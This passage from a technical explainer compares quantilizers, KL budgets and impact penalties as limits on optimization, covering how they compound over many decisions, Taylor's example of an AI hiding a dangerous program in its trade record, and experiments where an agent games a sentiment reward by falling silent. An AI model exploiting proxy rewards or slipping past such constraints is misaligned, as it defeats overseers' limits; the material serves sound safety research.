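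A variant of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration. The worst case then depends only on how each feature's average changes, much as AUP depends only on the auxiliary values. Chi-squared divergence fits the same pattern, because √χ² is the largest change in expected value over all functions whose variance under π0 is at most 1. The only reason it isn't an integral probability metric is that this class of functions changes with π0. The variant also shares AUP's weakness, since its worst-case performance declined when Liu and colleagues tested it on true rewards with features that it hadn't seen in training.

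In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained a safe policy, a policy that exploits the proxy, and the intended policy in four gridworlds, then checked whether any weight on the occupancy divergence ranked the intended policy first. The table shows the percentage of ten runs in which such a weight existed, for two ways of adding randomness to the trained policies.

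| Randomness | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random actions | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random actions | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The failures happen for the same reason that no impact weight selects the middle plan. A suitable weight exists only if reaching the intended policy gains more proxy reward per unit of divergence than moving from there to the exploit. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes the proxy reward for each rock +10 instead of −1, so the exploit is always worth the extra divergence. The test compares only three policies and doesn't train one with the penalty, so a compromise policy might do better than the table suggests.

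A good base policy may also be unavailable. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use the reference policy for comparison instead of as an anchor. People compare its behaviour with that of the optimized policy, and the method learns a correction to the proxy reward from their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell et al. reason that a few wrong rewards often cause most of the harm, so correcting those may be enough.

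### Bounds on expected impact

Although an impact penalty isn't a divergence, a limit on divergence can still limit impact. The cost theorem behind quantilizers covers every non-negative cost, and the impact d(a) is one. A ratio cap of 1/q therefore gives

E_π[d] ≤ (1/q) · E_π0[d].

If ordinary actions have an average impact of 0.02 and the designer will accept an average of 1, any q of at least 0.02 keeps the average impact within that limit. This is the closest thing to a conversion between an impact budget and q, but it works in only one direction, because a zero-impact action that nobody has ever taken would satisfy any impact budget but violate every ratio cap.

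The bound is useless for the robot in the hall because the staff choose the storeroom 99% of the time, so copying them gives the robot an average scaled penalty of 0.708. With q = 0.01 the bound is 70.8, but no move has a penalty above 0.714.

For a KL budget δ, the bound on expected score applies with d in place of U:

E_π[d] ≤ β ln E_π0[exp(d/β)] + βδ, for every β > 0.

Here β is only a number to minimize over. As with scores, the bound exists only if large impacts are exponentially rare under π0. The table compares the limits for a budget of 4.605 nats, which corresponds to q = 0.01. The last three columns give the highest expected impact each limit allows when the designer knows the whole distribution of impacts.

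| Impact of base actions | Base average | Base average × 100 | Ratio cap | Rényi order 2 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 100 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 with probability one in a million, otherwise 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 380 |
| Above x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1 | 1.5 | 150 | 7.0 | 8.8 | no limit |

When large impacts are exponentially rare, a KL budget limits the average impact almost as well as a ratio cap. In the second row, the one-in-a-million catastrophe from earlier has an impact of 1,000, and the KL budget is again by far the loosest limit.

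If no action can have an impact above D, a small KL budget of δ nats gives a simpler guarantee. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √(δ/2), so the expected impact can rise by at most D · √(δ/2). A budget of 0.02 nats therefore allows a rise of at most a tenth of D. At 2 nats the bound equals D, so it no longer limits the rise.

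## How the settings add up over many decisions

A language model makes a separate choice for each token (a word or part of a word), and a trading program may place thousands of orders a day. How tightly a ratio cap of 8 or a KL budget of 0.01 nats restrains such a system depends on whether the designer applies it to each choice, to a complete answer, to an episode (one run of a task from start to finish) or to everything the system ever does.

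### Quantilizing two games

Taylor illustrated the problem with two independent games. In each game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, and the base distribution is uniform. One system quantilizes each game separately with q = 0.125, so it draws both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. Another quantilizes the pair of games with q = 0.125, so it draws from the eighth of pairs with the highest total scores, which are those that add up to at least 1.5.

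| | Each game separately | The pair together |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the system may choose | both numbers at least 0.875 | sum at least 1.5 |
| Base probability of those pairs | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| Largest joint density ratio | 64 | 8 |
| Expected total score | 1.875 | 1.667 |

Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. The base distribution causes it once in 64 attempts. The system that quantilizes each game separately causes it every time, or 64 times as often. The system that quantilizes the pair causes it once in eight attempts, or 8 times as often as the base distribution.

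At the same joint cap of 64, quantilizing the pair with q = 1/64 also gives a slightly higher expected total than quantilizing each game separately (1.882 compared with 1.875).

Quantilizing each of k decisions separately allows a joint ratio of up to 1/qᵏ. A designer who wants a joint cap of 100 over 1,000 decisions has to set q at 0.9954, which removes only the worst 0.46% of options in each decision.

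### Harm in the pattern of decisions

Quantilizing each decision separately gives a much better guarantee if the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual decisions. In the two games, each number has a density ratio of at most 8, so its expected cost is at most 8 times its expected cost under the base distribution. The expected total cost is therefore also at most 8 times the base's, and the same argument works for any number of decisions.

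Taylor's stock-trading example shows what this assumption leaves out. An AI buys or sells one share every minute, and under the base distribution each choice is a fair coin flip. A computer elsewhere records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. The AI chooses its trades so that the record is the code of a dangerous AI.

No single trade has a density ratio above 2, so under the additive assumption the AI is at most twice as costly as the coin. But the coin would produce the AI's exact record of trades with probability 2^(−1,000,000), so the joint density ratio is 2^1,000,000 and the KL divergence is about 693,000 nats. Even a cap of a billion on the joint density ratio would make that record practically impossible.

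Taylor notes that a system that quantilized each trade separately would not write the program, because it would choose each trade for its own score. The danger comes from a system that plans its trades together and has to satisfy only the additive constraint. Taylor left open whether some intermediate constraint could allow separate quantilizing and still forbid the hidden program. One commenter suggested guarding only against cost functions that a machine-learning system could learn, which would also make the constraint easier to train against.

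### How ratios, nats and impact combine

The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of each action given the earlier ones. The joint density ratio is therefore a product too:

π(a₁, …, a_T)/π0(a₁, …, a_T) = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T, where r_t = π(a_t | earlier actions)/π0(a_t | earlier actions).

If every r_t is at most C, the joint ratio is at most Cᵀ, so ratio caps multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging that sum under π gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

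total KL = Σ E_π[KL of step t, given the earlier actions].

The average is over histories that the new policy produces, not those of the base policy. If the environment responds between actions, the probabilities of its responses are the same under both policies, so they cancel from the ratio.

An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q of answers has a divergence of ln(1/q), so 10 nats matches ranking whole answers and keeping the best one in 22,000. The table shows how much looser a setting becomes when the designer applies it to each token instead of the whole answer.

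| Setting | Applied to the whole answer | Applied to each of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.99 | cap of 1.01, 0.01 nats | cap of about 23,000, up to 10.05 nats |
| Best-of-2 | cap of 2, up to 0.19 nats | cap of about 10³⁰¹, up to 193 nats |
| KL budget of 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats | 10 nats |

A KL coefficient β can keep the same value, because it sets the penalty per nat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives its reward at the end of the answer and a KL penalty at each token. The penalties add up to β times the log density ratio of the whole answer, so β means the same as it would if the designer applied a single penalty to the whole answer.

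Averaging the penalty over tokens changes this. With β = 0.1, a divergence of 10 nats lowers the reward by 1 point if the designer sums the penalty over tokens, but by only 0.001 if they average it over 1,000 tokens. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model to design catalytic materials, averages its KL estimate this way. It also divides the log probability in the reward term by the answer's length, which keeps the two terms in proportion.

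Discounting has a similar effect. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that penalizing KL at each state is the same as penalizing it over the full trajectory when the discount factor is 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a KL of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens counts as 1 nat instead of 10.

Impact penalties don't add up by a single rule, because their total depends on the baseline. In the example of the robot in the hall, moving to the workshop changes the three Q-values by 0.29 in total, and so does moving back. The table shows the sum of these changes over ten steps, without SCALE or discounting.

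| What the robot does | Each step compared with waiting | Each step compared with the starting state | Only the last step compared with the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the workshop and stays | 0.29 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| Goes to the workshop, returns at once and waits | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Goes back and forth five times | 2.9 | 1.45 | 0 |

With an impact budget of 1 for the ten steps, comparing each step with waiting forbids only the back-and-forth route. Comparing each step with the starting state also forbids staying in the workshop. Checking only the last step permits all three routes. A limit of 0.3 on each step's impact, measured against waiting, would also permit all three, however long the robot continued.

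### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to Markov decision processes. Her method, quantilal control, keeps the assumption that costs add up over time but attaches them to states. Each state s has an unknown penalty P(s), which is zero or more. The designer assumes only that a trusted reference policy has an average penalty of at most 1, with later steps counting for less. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed value of

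average reward − η · average penalty,

where η weights the penalty and the guarantee covers every P that meets the assumption.

Let Z_π(s) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s. As in Taylor's cost theorem, the worst case puts the whole penalty on the state where the new policy's share has grown by the largest factor. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time there, the penalty can be as high as 100, and a policy that spends 30% of its time there has an average penalty of 30. The worst average penalty therefore equals the largest ratio of the two shares, and the agent maximizes

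E_{Z_π}[R] − η · max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_ref(s).

This objective accounts for some dangers that a cap on individual actions misses. Suppose a robot can reach an archive only by turning left at ten junctions in a row, and the staff turn left half the time at each. A robot that always turns left has a density ratio of 2 at every junction, but it spends 1,024 times as much time in the archive as the staff do. Its penalty under quantilal control is therefore at least 1,024η.

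The weight η can play the same role as k in Taylor's bound on true value. If η is the average amount by which the proxy overestimates the true reward under the reference policy, the agent's guaranteed value is a lower bound on its true value.

Kosoy proved that a computer can find both this value and a suitable policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, using linear programming for the value. With geometric discounting, the agent needs only the current state to follow the policy. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, this policy may have to randomize, and it varies with the agent's starting state. It also can't be described simply as the top fraction of anything, because there are distributions over states that no policy can produce.

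The method requires the designer to know how actions lead to states. It also handles patterns of decisions only if the state records them. In the stock-trading example, the state would have to include the whole record of trades, which gives more than 2^1,000,000 states. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states is useless at that size.

### When the base distribution is an imitation

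The designer often trusts people's behaviour, but π0 is a model that imitates them. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to such a model and still do things that people never would.

A policy can have a small KL divergence from a model of people's behavior but a large one from people themselves, even when people's divergence from the model is small. Suppose the model matches people except that it gives a probability of 0.5% to an action they never take. The KL divergence of people from the model is only 0.005 nats. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model, but infinite divergence from people.

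The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a method that mixes the predictions of all computer programs and gives a program of length L bits an initial weight of 2^(−L). If something happens for the first time, then for any target below the highest achievable expected score, some policy beats that target with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits. The bound Δ is a constant plus the lengths of the shortest programs that describe the score function, the new event, and the target multiplied by the imitator's probability for the history so far.

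For each program in the mixture, the proof constructs a variant that behaves identically until the event and then follows the high-scoring policy. The variant is at most Δ bits longer, so its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Both make the same predictions before the event, so training data from that period doesn't change their relative weights. After the event, the variants together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it.

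This last inequality also limits the density ratio to 2^Δ, so a ratio cap of 2^Δ would permit the policy too. If Δ is 1,000 bits, the divergence is at most 693 nats, no matter how many actions follow. Over a million actions, that averages less than 0.0007 nats per action. A much smaller lifetime budget might block the policy, but it would leave little room for useful optimization.

The agent can also save its KL budget for later. By the chain rule, copying the imitator adds nothing to the total KL divergence, so the agent can wait for a suitable event and then use the whole budget. More training data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

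The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy fits within the KL budget. This is dangerous only if such policies are harmful, for example because they seize control of the reward. Solomonoff induction also cannot be computed, so the researchers looked for similar behaviour in a real language model.

In one experiment, an agent was trained to play a teacher in a written conversation. The Mixtral base model served as both the reference policy and the student. The reward, from 0 to 1, measured how positive the student's replies were. A fixed penalty per token either failed to restrain the agent or stopped it from learning, so the experiment used a policy that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole 256-token episode.

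With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because after those the base model also assigned a high probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

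The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations (a probability of about e⁻¹⁰) has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from human behaviour but within 10 nats of the model.

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the episode and kept the total budget the same, which halved the average KL per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. They therefore advise developers to think about total KL instead of KL per token.

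The experiment had only three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, and the researchers discarded one of the four because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. The results support the claim that an agent can switch an imitator into a simple pattern with little KL divergence, but they don't test whether the highest-scoring policies are simple, since silence is simple for other reasons.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader replied that a system able to predict rewards in a new situation could probably predict normal behaviour there too. Another answered that reward can be predicted in more situations than normal behaviour can, because people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it.

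### Imitators that hold back when uncertain

The remedy in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. If three plausible models assign probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero to an action, the imitator assigns it zero. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never overstates an action's probability, so any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute this imitator.

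Kalai, Kalai and Zamir's *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) presents a related method that works with existing models. The method picks one of several models at random and draws a response from it. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all the models. After R rejections it abstains. The chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

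R works like a ratio cap and has the same problem with repetition. Kalai and colleagues prove the guarantee for each prompt separately and warn that information leaks can accumulate. A response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or 4 bits for R = 15, so 1,000 responses can leak at most 4,000 bits. The method often abstains if the safe models give very different probabilities to the same response.

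### Resetting the baseline after each update

Like the ratio limits of Ao and colleagues, other settings compound when each training round measures divergence from the latest policy instead of π0. If the score stays the same and each round finds the exact optimum, q, n and β compound as follows.

| Setting in each round | Equivalent setting from π0 after k rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | qᵏ | three rounds at 0.1 equal one at 0.001 |
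| n | nᵏ | five rounds of best-of-4 equal best-of-1,024 |
| β | β/k | ten rounds at β = 1 equal one at β = 0.1 |

The rule for β holds because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(U/β) again. With continuous scores, the KL divergence of best-of-4 rises from 0.64 nats after one round to 5.93 after five. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) use this kind of repetition deliberately in *BOND*. They train a model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution and move the reference as training proceeds, which saves computation.

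The total KL divergence from π0 can grow faster than the number of rounds. With normally distributed scores, each round shifts the distribution by the same amount, and the divergence from π0 grows with the square of the total shift. After 100 rounds of 0.01 nats each, the policy is 100 nats from π0, not the 1 nat you would get by adding the rounds. The chain rule doesn't apply because it adds up divergences over successive actions measured from one fixed base, and each round is measured from the previous round's policy.

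A second penalty, measured from the fixed original model, stops the drift. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) adds this penalty when training image generators, because a moving reference alone lets the model drift to images where the reward model is unreliable. If both penalties are KL penalties and each round finds the exact optimum, the policy settles at the Boltzmann tilt set by the fixed penalty's coefficient. The moving penalty's coefficient affects only how quickly it gets there. According to the paper, a large fixed penalty can slow learning.

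Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared starting points over four rounds of training, with a new reward model in each. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When training continued from the latest policy, later rounds began at a much higher KL divergence, and the policy could not recover once it had exploited a faulty reward model. Blending the latest policy with its own starting point gave steady improvement but did not catch up within four rounds. They add that restarting limits how much the model can gain from continued training.

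A fixed baseline can also hold a model back. *ARMOR* (2026) continued training a mathematics model from its best checkpoint and found that a KL penalty measured from the original base model quickly worsened performance, so it used the best checkpoint as the reference instead. A designer who does this can still track the total change by measuring every version from the same original model, as *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) does. That paper uses KL(π0 ‖ π), averaged over the original model's behaviour, because its main concern is models losing existing abilities during fine-tuning. The result is in nats, but it isn't comparable with a budget on KL(π ‖ π0).
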